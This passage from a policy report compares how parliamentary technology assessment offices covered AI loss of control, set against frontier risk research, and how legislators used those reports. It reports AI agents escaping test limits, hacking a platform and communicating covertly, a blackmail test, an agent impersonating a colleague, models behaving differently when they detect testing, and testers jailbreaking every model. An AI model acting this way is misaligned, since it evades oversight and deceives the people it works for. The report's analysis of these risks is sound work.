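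Passive loss of control doesn't require a singularity, so OPECST's ranking doesn't cover it. The Enquete Commission and TAB had already described a milder version when they warned about people relying too readily on computers' advice.

According to the Library, experts agreed that current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, AI would be able to. Some thought losing control of an AI that ran weapons or financial systems could threaten humanity's existence. Members already needed an update after the OpenAI agents' escape that July.

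The Library also listed proposals without endorsing any. The Center for AI Safety wanted cloud computing companies to be liable for escaped AI running on their machines, and it wanted countries to agree on a shared off switch. The research organisation RAND recommended clear criteria for detecting loss of control and plans for containing it. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence. The government had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but had not published a bill.

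### The Paris hearing of April 2026

Loss of control came up several times at OPECST's hearing of 2 April 2026, recorded in *Où va l'IA ?* (2026). Sabatou recalled the views of two experts OPECST had heard for its 2024 report. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had expected progress to slow, as digging does at a layer of granite, while Bengio had thought AGI could arrive very soon.

Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher on OPECST's scientific council, said people present human control as the safeguard against AI's errors, and asked whether such control would always be possible. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria said loss of control was one of the problems that AI agents raise. Arthur Grimonpont, the safety advocate who wanted a binding international agreement, also testified. Senator Narassiguin said existential risks were still present but had been set aside.

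The seven recommendations that OPECST adopted four weeks later, on 30 April, do not mention AGI or loss of control either. The recommendation to apply European rules strictly would help a little, because the AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models.

### The reports by date

| Text | AGI or loss of control | Timescale | How harm would arise | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST, 2017 | Mentioned and dismissed | Rejects claims that superhuman AI is close | Treats catastrophe stories as unfounded | Public debate and education |
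| GAO, 2018 | AGI defined | Some observers: unlikely for decades | Focus on bias, hacking and job losses from existing AI | Deal with nearer AI first |
| STOA essays, 2018 | Discussed at length; authors disagree | From this century to never | Misaligned goals, arms races, artificial suffering | Certification, alignment research, charters, bans |
| STOA briefings, 2019 | Mentioned and dismissed | Centuries | Self-replicating robots | Base the debate on specific methods and probabilities |
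| Enquete Commission, 2020 | Mentioned as remote | Distant | Focus on existing or near-term systems | Special rules for high-risk uses |
| TAB, 2023 | Not a main topic | None prominent | Focus on disinformation and overreliance | International rules such as the AI Act |
| EPTA, 2023 | Not a main topic | None prominent | Focus on democracy, health, education and work | None specific to AGI in the synthesis |
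| POST explainer, December 2023 | Loss of control mentioned | Future systems | AI evades human oversight | No recommendations, by rule |
| POST policy briefing, January 2024 | Absent from the key points | None in the key points | Focus on privacy, work, security and other current issues | No recommendations, by rule |
| EPTA, 2024 | Not a main topic | None prominent | Focus on deepfakes and dependence on foreign companies | National models, fact-checking, supervision |
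| OPECST, 2024 | AGI defined; called possible but uncertain | Not soon; perhaps medium or long term | AI surpasses people and harms them | No recommendation specific to AGI |
| GAO Spotlight, 2025 | AGI not mentioned; blackmail test reported | None for AGI | Agents misread goals or act unethically | Questions about testing and monitoring |
| Lords Library, January 2026 | Loss of control explained | Experts disagree | Poor supervision, or AI that undermines it | Lists others' proposals |
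| OPECST, April 2026 | Raised at the hearing; absent from the recommendations | Witnesses and members cite opposing views | Agents that people can't supervise | Strict use of existing rules |

"Not a main topic" is weaker than "not mentioned", because a long report can refer to AGI in passing.

### Reasons for caution

The offices had good reasons to be careful. Predictions about AI have often been wrong. Bentley recalled that the computing pioneer Claude Shannon predicted in 1961 that laboratories would produce something close to a science fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. An office that repeated a forecast like that could lose the trust of members it also advises on other subjects. Members also have little time, and biased software was already harming people.

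Pinker also argued at the 2017 workshop that people already had nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat might make them give up on the future. Häggström replied that if the danger is real, ignoring it could get everyone killed, and that nobody can find out whether it is real without discussing it.

These are good reasons for an office to admit that it doesn't know when AGI will arrive, but not for telling members that it is far away. Häggström warned against treating an uncertain date as a distant one. The Lords Library avoided this mistake in a briefing that takes about 15 minutes to read. The briefing explained how people might lose control of AI, reported that experts disagreed about how likely this was, and made no recommendations.

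## How do the reports compare with research on frontier AI risk?

The assessment offices mostly studied how AI affects the people who use it or depend on its decisions, while researchers on frontier AI tested what the most capable models can do. The offices therefore told legislators a lot about discrimination and public services, but little about biological weapons or how quickly AI agents were improving. They were late to examine biological misuse, which companies and researchers were publicly warning about by 2025. Their caution about loss of control is easier to defend, because even in February 2026 specialists thought current systems couldn't cause it.

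### What frontier researchers found

The broadest official review of severe risks from advanced AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the series, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The report groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as job losses. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to detect when they were being tested, which makes safety tests harder to trust.

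The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models itself, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 of them. In late 2023, the best models almost never finished software tasks that would take an expert an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they succeeded over 40 percent of the time. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

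AISI also asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. Workable instructions are only one step towards a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds people back.

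AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. This took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The testers also searched over 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming to hide their abilities. They found no model that reasoned openly about doing this, though a few noticed they were being tested and behaved differently.

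Outsiders can't fully check these results because AISI doesn't name the models and keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret. AISI also helped run the secretariat for the international report, so the report and these results are not entirely independent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

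### Different systems, harms and evidence

The table describes tendencies, and some reports are exceptions. Neither side formally ranked all the harms, so the second row shows which ones each side stressed.

| | Legislatures' offices | Frontier-risk researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AI in hospitals, police forces, workplaces and government; chatbots and agents since 2023 | The most capable general-purpose models, sometimes before release |
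| Harms stressed | Discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, job losses, dependence on foreign companies | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, loss of control; also job losses and overreliance |
| Evidence | Literature, interviews and expert panels; agency records in GAO's audits | Direct tests by AISI and METR; literature and expert review in the international report |
| Time horizon | Mostly the present and the next few years | Current abilities and recent trends; scenarios up to 2030 in the international report |
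| Policies | Rules for particular uses, procurement, training, research funding, national models | Testing before release, safeguards, incident reports, preparing society for failures |

The most important difference between the reports and research on frontier AI risk is their evidence. GAO's audit of generative AI in government could show Congress how many projects there were, but not whether someone could use the same model to plan an attack. GAO's covert investigation of AI platforms is an exception.

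Direct tests can also help with the subjects the offices cared about. EPTA's members worried in 2024 about AI and elections, but had little evidence of lasting effects. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32 percent of chatbot users had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 election. It also ran an experiment comparing chatbots with internet searches. Chatbots increased people's belief in accurate information, and reduced their belief in false information, by almost the same amount as searches did. Other studies have found more harm, and this one didn't cover deepfakes, but it would have been useful in a briefing on disinformation.

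Frontier research also has large gaps. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International AI Safety Report in 2026 to focus on risks from the most capable AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left broader effects to others, including a UN scientific panel. A legislator who relied only on their 2026 report wouldn't learn how to prevent a welfare agency's software from discriminating, or when German law lets an official automate a decision.

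Procurement is another example. GAO examined 44 AI contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, according to FedScoop. Officials at the four audited agencies told GAO that their policies didn't require them to collect lessons from past purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked.

The offices usually discussed loss of control briefly and said little about biological misuse. GAO's 2024 assessment mentioned that companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons, but it gave no results. None of the five risks to people in GAO's 2025 report was specifically about such weapons.

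### The 30 percent figure

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on AI agents, published on 10 September, cited a study in which the best agent could finish only about 30 percent of software development tasks by itself. The Spotlight doesn't identify the study, its date or the models, but the wording closely matches *TheAgentCompany* (2024) by Xu, Song and colleagues, which is almost certainly the source.

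Xu and colleagues built an imaginary software company, with internal websites and AI-simulated colleagues, and gave agents 175 tasks. They first released the paper in December 2024 and later added newer models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, completed the most tasks, at 30.3 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed, so it gave another user that person's name.

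Only 69 of the tasks involved software development. Gemini completed 38 percent of those but just one of the 12 finance tasks, which included filling in a tax form. GAO's wording therefore understated how well the agent could program and omitted how badly it did at some ordinary office work.

The figure was already a little old in September 2025, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that METR would expect it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly this length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

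Later results depend heavily on the test. METR mostly uses software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for the leading model at the end of 2025 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) tests agents on long tasks that involve many applications. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) gave newer models an older test of office work, such as sending emails and booking meetings. *EverydayBench* (2026) covers everyday digital work, including planning, comparing and looking things up, and has a strict pass mark.

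| Period | Test | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | TheAgentCompany | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% |
| October 2025 | The Tool Decathlon | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Under 40% |
| Late 2025 | METR time horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| June 2026 | WorkBench | Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | EverydayBench | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | 54.55% |
| November 2026 | METR time horizon | Models including GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

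Only METR's test has results here from both late 2025 and late 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon grew about eightfold in a year. The exact horizon lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the rate of growth hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

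The measure also has a statistical problem, but it matters less here because it affects tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, and GPT-5 was already well past that range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks in this range hardly get harder for AI as they get longer, so a model can move through it quickly without improving much.

The WorkBench result warrants more caution. GPT-4 had completed 43 percent of the tasks in 2024, but Styles and Miller later corrected errors that had made the test unfair. When they ran the same GPT-4 model on both versions, it scored 49 percent on the original and 57 percent on the corrected one. The answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

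A member of Congress who quoted the 30 percent figure in a November 2026 debate on programmers' jobs would have badly underestimated the technology. The figure would have been less misleading about everyday office work, where the best agents still failed nearly half of EverydayBench's tasks. Neither test can show how many jobs AI will replace, because real jobs also involve colleagues, background knowledge and unwritten goals.

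### Why the offices covered less

Differences in subject explain part of the gap. World leaders asked Bengio and colleagues to review the evidence on general-purpose AI, and the researchers chose to concentrate on the most capable systems. The offices have to cover many subjects besides AI, including hospitals, schools, armies and power grids. Neutrality can't explain the gap, because Bengio and colleagues don't recommend policies either and still discuss loss of control at length.

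Members' requests probably matter more. GAO addressed its July 2025 report on generative AI in federal agencies to Senator Peters, then the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees those agencies. Such a committee naturally wants to know what the agencies are doing. When Lord Fairfax asked about control of advanced AI, the House of Lords Library produced a clear briefing on it. But GAO and POST can also choose subjects themselves, so members aren't solely responsible for what these offices cover.

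The need for cross-party agreement is a weaker explanation. It could keep a subject off TAB's programme or make OPECST's conclusions vaguer. But GAO and POST don't need members to vote on their reports, and they didn't cover catastrophic risk more thoroughly. OPECST's members do vote, and they unanimously adopted a 2024 report with about 11 pages on AGI.

Limited access to models partly explains why the offices seldom produced measurements of their own. Companies give AISI access to models, sometimes before release, while GAO had to rely largely on what developers told it. But an office doesn't need special access to review published research, which is most of what Bengio and colleagues did, or to run some tests. Xu and colleagues used models that anyone could pay for. They mainly needed labour, since 20 people spent about 3,000 hours creating the tasks. An office as small as POST couldn't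 easily do that for one briefing.

Slow production explains why the offices' reports contain old numbers better than it explains why they leave out some subjects. METR usually needs one or two weeks to evaluate a model once it has the tasks, while GAO takes about three months to produce a Spotlight. Reports on frontier AI risk also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and by March 2026 Cotra was reporting a time horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, more than double the late 2025 figure. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks.

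### Were the offices cautious or late?

Much of the evidence on loss of control came from theory and laboratory tests, and it did not justify announcing an imminent catastrophe in 2024. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without instructions. The offices therefore had good reason to concentrate on harms that were already happening. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

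Forecasting was also hard for specialists. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast was for the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had joined METR and thought her forecasts for software were much too low. It would be unfair to expect a general policy analyst to have done better.

The case that the offices were late rests on evidence available at the time. By January 2025, legislators could read the first *International AI Safety Report*, and later that year several companies said they couldn't rule out that their models could help novices with biological weapons. This was a current problem with a possible policy response, such as requiring tests before release, and an office could have explained it without predicting AGI. The Lords Library took a year to brief members on the first report's account of loss of control, and most of the assessment offices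 took longer or didn't do it.

AISI deserves some of the blame, because legislators' advisers couldn't have used results they hadn't seen. It began testing models in November 2023, and by its own account the models first beat biology PhDs on its questions in early 2024, but it didn't publish its first overview until December 2025.

There is some evidence that AI now speeds up its own development, which would make old figures even less reliable. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of this, but had no decisive evidence.

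The offices can't update every briefing that quickly, but they could at least print the model's name and release date beside any figure on what AI can do. If GAO had written "30 percent, for a model released in March 2025", a reader in late 2026 would have known to look for a newer number.

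## Did legislators use the reports, and how can anyone tell?

Members of Congress and their staff have clearly used GAO's work on AI. They have heard testimony based on it, quoted its numbers and asked its experts to comment on draft bills. But much of this evidence concerns GAO's audits and private advice, and it doesn't show that a technology assessment of AI changed a law. The UK Parliament's use of POST's briefings is harder to trace, partly because members can consult POST in confidence.

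### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Researchers who study how evidence affects policy distinguish between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. Suppose several members of Congress read GAO's finding that federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches before requiring any training in the technology.

One member drafts a clause that makes the training compulsory. This is instrumental use, because the report led to a specific decision. Another member had worried only about inaccurate software and now realises that it also matters who runs the searches. This is conceptual use, and it might not affect a vote for years. A colleague who has always wanted a ban quotes the number in a speech. This is symbolic use, because the number supports a position the member already held.

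Symbolic use isn't dishonest, and the speech may teach other members something. But all of these members could quote GAO in the same words, and the one who learned the most might never mention GAO.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it can show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in debates and committee reports | Someone knew of the report and thought it worth mentioning | Misses readers who don't cite it, and includes citations added for show |
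| Citations in bills | Very little | Bills mostly cite other laws |
| Testimony and briefings | The authors reached members or their staff | Doesn't show that anyone acted on what they heard |
| Downloads | General interest | Can't separate legislators from students, journalists and automated programs |
| Recommendations implemented | Agencies did what the auditors asked | Measures agencies, not legislators |
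| Interviews and surveys | How readers think a report affected them | People forget, are polite or don't reply |
| Tracing a provision to its source | Whether an idea could have come from the report | Slow, and the same idea often has several sources |

Download counts can also understate how many legislators a report reached. If one committee aide downloads a briefing and summarises it for 40 members, the website records one download.

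GAO surveys congressional staff on whether its products are useful, clear and timely. The responses can help GAO write better reports. But staff who liked a report are probably more likely to reply, and someone can find a report useful and still do what they had already planned.

Tracing legislation back to a report is the most demanding measure of whether legislators used it, and resemblance alone isn't enough to show that they did. Parts of the EU's AI Act resemble STOA's proposals, for example, but other people had already suggested most of those proposals.

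### Why the implementation rate measures something else

GAO's implementation rate is the share of its recommendations that agencies have carried out. For recommendations made five years earlier, it was 77 percent across the government and 86 percent at the Department of Homeland Security, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The rate does not measure how much of GAO's advice Congress took.

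The Department of Veterans Affairs illustrates the difference. ExecutiveGov reported, in an article on the department's disability claims, that it had carried out 28 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made since 2021. Legis1 (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, testified to a House subcommittee about GAO's work on those claims, as members examined the department's plans to automate decisions.

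The 28 completed recommendations show what the department did, while the hearing shows that members of Congress were interested. Members would have had even more reason to hold the hearing if the department had ignored all 43 recommendations. Congress can therefore make more use of a report when an agency has carried out fewer of its recommendations, as in 2019, when a committee chair publicly complained that the FBI had not acted on GAO's advice about facial recognition.

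The rate also depends on how long agencies have had to act. By early 2025, GAO's science team had made 210 recommendations in its audits. Agencies had agreed with 194 of them and carried out 94, or 45 percent of the total. About a third of those audits came from the latest fiscal year, so many of the recommendations were still new. Technology assessments and Spotlights make no recommendations, so they don't affect the rate.

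GAO counts its recommendations to Congress separately. It has made more than 1,150 since 2000, and nearly 80 percent of them are closed, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). Congress may have acted on fewer than that, because GAO also closes recommendations when changing circumstances make them irrelevant.

Another 277 of GAO's recommendations to Congress were still open in April 2026. GAO found bills that would at least partly deal with 103 of them. Members were evidently working on the same problems as GAO, but they may have got their ideas elsewhere. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one. In the year to May 2026, Congress fully dealt with 11 recommendations.

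In some cases, there is convincing evidence that legislators acted on a recommendation. GAO recommended that Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury, which could then stop payments to dead people. Congress allowed this for three years in a law of December 2020. By January 2026 both chambers had passed a bill to make it permanent, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026). The connection is easy to see because Congress changed the law that GAO had said needed changing. An AI assessment that only sets out options is unlikely to be so easy to connect to a later law.

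### What GAO counts

GAO publishes many figures about its work for Congress. Some of the periods below overlap, and most of the figures cover subjects besides AI.

| Period | GAO's figure | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2025 | 32 technology assessments and 53 Spotlights | Science and technology |
| 2023 and 2024 | More than 67 consultations with congressional staff | AI |
| 2023 and 2024 | Advice on 17 draft bills | AI and some other subjects |
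| 2023 and 2024 | Witnesses at 6 hearings; help for staff preparing hearings on 15 occasions | Science and technology |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 8 technology assessments and 8 Spotlights | Science and technology |
| Fiscal year 2025 | More than 640 instances of technical assistance | All |
| Fiscal year 2026 | 663 products, 47 testimonies and work for 93 percent of full committees | All |

These figures measure how much GAO did and how widely Congress called on it, but not what members did with the results. In 2022, for example, more than 500 congressional staff registered for four GAO seminars on AI. Some may not have attended, and even attendance figures wouldn't show whether staff later used what they heard.

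The categories are also loose. In the same 2025 document, GAO calls its 60 or more publications on AI since 2018 audit reports in one place and "reports and other publications" in another. It calls the 17 draft bills AI legislation, but their subjects included quantum cybersecurity training and preparing for infectious diseases.

GAO's advice on draft bills is the most promising sign of instrumental use, because staff can still change the text. In one case, GAO's experts advised a committee's staff on several important AI bills for six months before the committee met to amend them, and sometimes replied within 24 hours. In March 2024 they also commented on a draft bill to set safeguards for the government's use of AI. GAO did not say what changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff took its advice.

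Writing assessments presumably makes GAO's experts better at this work. An assessment could therefore improve a bill even if nobody in Congress opened it, and that effect would not show up in citation or download counts.

Testimony is easier to check because it is public. GAO's testimony to Congress on 26 June 2018, three months after it published its first AI assessment, is direct evidence that a technology assessment reached legislators. GAO presented the assessment's findings and told members that AI would have far-reaching effects on society even if the technology stopped advancing that day.

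In GAO's May 2023 testimony, Ariga presented the AI accountability framework and drew on a report about staff with digital skills, which discussed a new academy to train them. Neither document was a technology assessment, so the testimony is evidence about the use of other products.

GAO also makes broader claims. GAO (2026) reported in November that Congress had approved more than 60 directives "consistent with our work and recommendations" in the annual defence law. A directive can be consistent with GAO's work even if the people who drafted it never saw that work. GAO's examples were the condition of military barracks and the safety of drones, not AI. GAO made a stronger claim about spending bills, saying that its work had informed more than 30 provisions, but those examples, such as sharing information on cyber threats, were not about AI either.

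### The task force, the request and the bills

A bipartisan House task force on AI published a 273-page report on 17 December 2024. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) notes that the report used GAO's finding that 20 of 23 federal agencies had reported using AI. The figure comes from GAO's audit work. It probably helped readers understand how common AI had become, which is conceptual use, but it doesn't favour any particular policy.

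In June 2024, GAO's experts also met with the task force's staff to discuss AI in health care, which GAO had covered in several technology assessments. Anything the staff learned in that meeting would not show up in a count of citations.

Another House report from the same month, the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization AI Flash Report* (2024), lists GAO alongside OMB and NIST among bodies that had issued guidance on AI. The committee evidently knew that GAO had published something relevant, but the listing doesn't show whether GAO's work affected the committee's views.

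On 18 February 2026, the leaders of the House Science Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine the federal and state laws that govern AI, including older laws that could apply to it. Brian Babin, who chairs the committee, and Jay Obernolte, who chairs its research subcommittee, quoted a recommendation for such a study from the task force's report. Instrumental use is rarely this easy to see. But the report they used was the task force's, not one of GAO's, and Obernolte had chaired the task force.

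Their letter is short enough to check every citation in it for GAO's March 2018 assessment of AI, which had suggested updating regulation and which GAO had sent to the same committee. This check covers only the letter and the day they sent it.

| Search term | Times it appears | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "GAO" | 1 | The sentence asking GAO to do the review |
| "Government Accountability Office" | 1 | The address |
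| "Technology assessment" | 0 | |
| "Emerging Opportunities" (from the 2018 report's subtitle) | 0 | |

The letter does not cite the 2018 report, and none of its four footnotes cites any other GAO publication. This is weak evidence that the members had ignored GAO's work. They had little reason to cite GAO's old reports to GAO itself, and one of their footnotes cites the task force's report, which had used GAO's figures, so some of GAO's work may have reached them indirectly. A search of several years of hearings and committee reports would reveal much more than one letter does.

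Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to regulate companies that develop the most capable AI models. It would license private organisations to check how well the largest of these companies control catastrophic risks. GAO would have to report every year on whether those organisations were independent of the AI industry, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have GAO identify risks and obstacles relating to AI. Neither is law, and the FRONTIER Act's supporters have since revised their bill.

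The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows why citations in bills reveal so little about whether legislators used the reports. In the sections that define its terms and tell officials which regulations to write, the bill cites earlier laws but no research by GAO or anyone else. The bill's scope is more informative. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, an idea that probably came from elsewhere because GAO's assessments had hardly discussed it.

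Other members have also asked GAO for work on AI. Rep. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, requested a review of how attackers use it and wrote that the challenges of countering them were "not well understood", according to Nextgov's *GAO*. Requests like this show that members trust GAO to do new work, but not that they read its earlier reports. The signs of Congress's interest in GAO may also come from fewer people than they seem to, since Obernolte chaired the task force, signed the letter and introduced the FRONTIER Act.

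### POST in the UK Parliament

Anyone can search the UK Parliament's debates and committee reports for mentions of POST, but a search for "post" also finds mentions of post offices and ministerial posts. Searching for "POSTnote", "Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology" and the titles of individual briefings would work better.

Even a careful search would miss indirect use. For example, a peer might repeat a point that the House of Lords Library took from POST's December 2023 explainer, and credit only the Library or no one. POST also makes no recommendations, so an implementation rate can't be calculated.

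Some kinds of select committee document are much better than others for counting citations. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September 2026 about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

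Onwurah asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents, how confident the government was in companies' safety tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She relied on what had been "widely reported" for the facts and didn't name POST, the parliamentary libraries or any research.

This doesn't mean she had overlooked a POST briefing. The incident was less than ten weeks old. POST had not yet published its project on the future of AI, and its January 2024 policy briefing would have been little help on loss of control.

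Letters to ministers often have no references. Select committees' full reports are a better record because their footnotes usually link particular statements to evidence. A researcher could search two years of those reports for the title and number of POST's January 2024 briefing, and note whether each citation supports a recommendation or only provides background.

### Separating influence from coincidence

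A better study would have to start before GAO publishes an assessment. Researchers would list the draft's most distinctive proposals, then search earlier bills, state laws, news stories and campaign papers to make sure nobody else was already making them. A proposal that a person should approve important decisions would be useless here because so many people make it. GAO's November 2026 option of keeping rule-based software as a fallback for an AI security tool is more specific, but researchers would still have to check where else it had appeared.

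GAO would then randomly divide the 435 voting members of the House into two groups. Members in one group would get a personal briefing when the assessment came out, and the others would get theirs six months later. This is practical because GAO already approaches members on its own initiative. In 2024, its senior officials contacted more than 150 members to tell them about its services. Nobody would lose access to the assessment, because it would be public, and GAO would still help anyone who asked.

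During those six months, people who didn't know which members had received the briefing would search bills, amendments, letters and hearing transcripts for the distinctive proposals. Suppose 26 of the 218 members briefed early used one of them, compared with 11 of the other 217. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 such studies. If the numbers were 15 and 11, chance could easily explain the difference.

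To help identify each kind of use, the researchers could also ask members and their staff a few factual questions and record their positions on AI policy, both before publication and at the end of the six months. A member who understood the subject better afterwards would probably have made conceptual use of the briefing, while one who quoted it to support a position already on record would have used it symbolically.

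The experiment would have weaknesses. Members and their aides talk to one another, so the proposals would spread to offices that had not yet been briefed and make GAO's influence look smaller than it was. Six months is also too short to show the effect of an idea that takes years to matter. And the experiment would measure the effect of a report with a personal briefing, which is probably larger than that of a report alone.

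It also couldn't show where a particular clause in a law came from. For that, GAO and the committees would have to save dated copies of each draft bill and of GAO's comments on it. A clause that was in the draft before GAO commented can't have come from the comments. If staff added it the next day in GAO's words, and nobody else had suggested it, GAO was very probably the source. Researchers would also interview the bill's drafters soon after they finished, and ask where each clause came from before revealing that the study was about GAO.

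A study would need the drafts on which staff rejected GAO's advice as well as the drafts on which they accepted it. GAO advised on 17 drafts in 2023 and 2024 combined. At that rate, a study would have about 50 after six years. Committees might refuse to show drafts to outsiders while a bill is under negotiation, but they could agree to release them after each two-year Congress ends.
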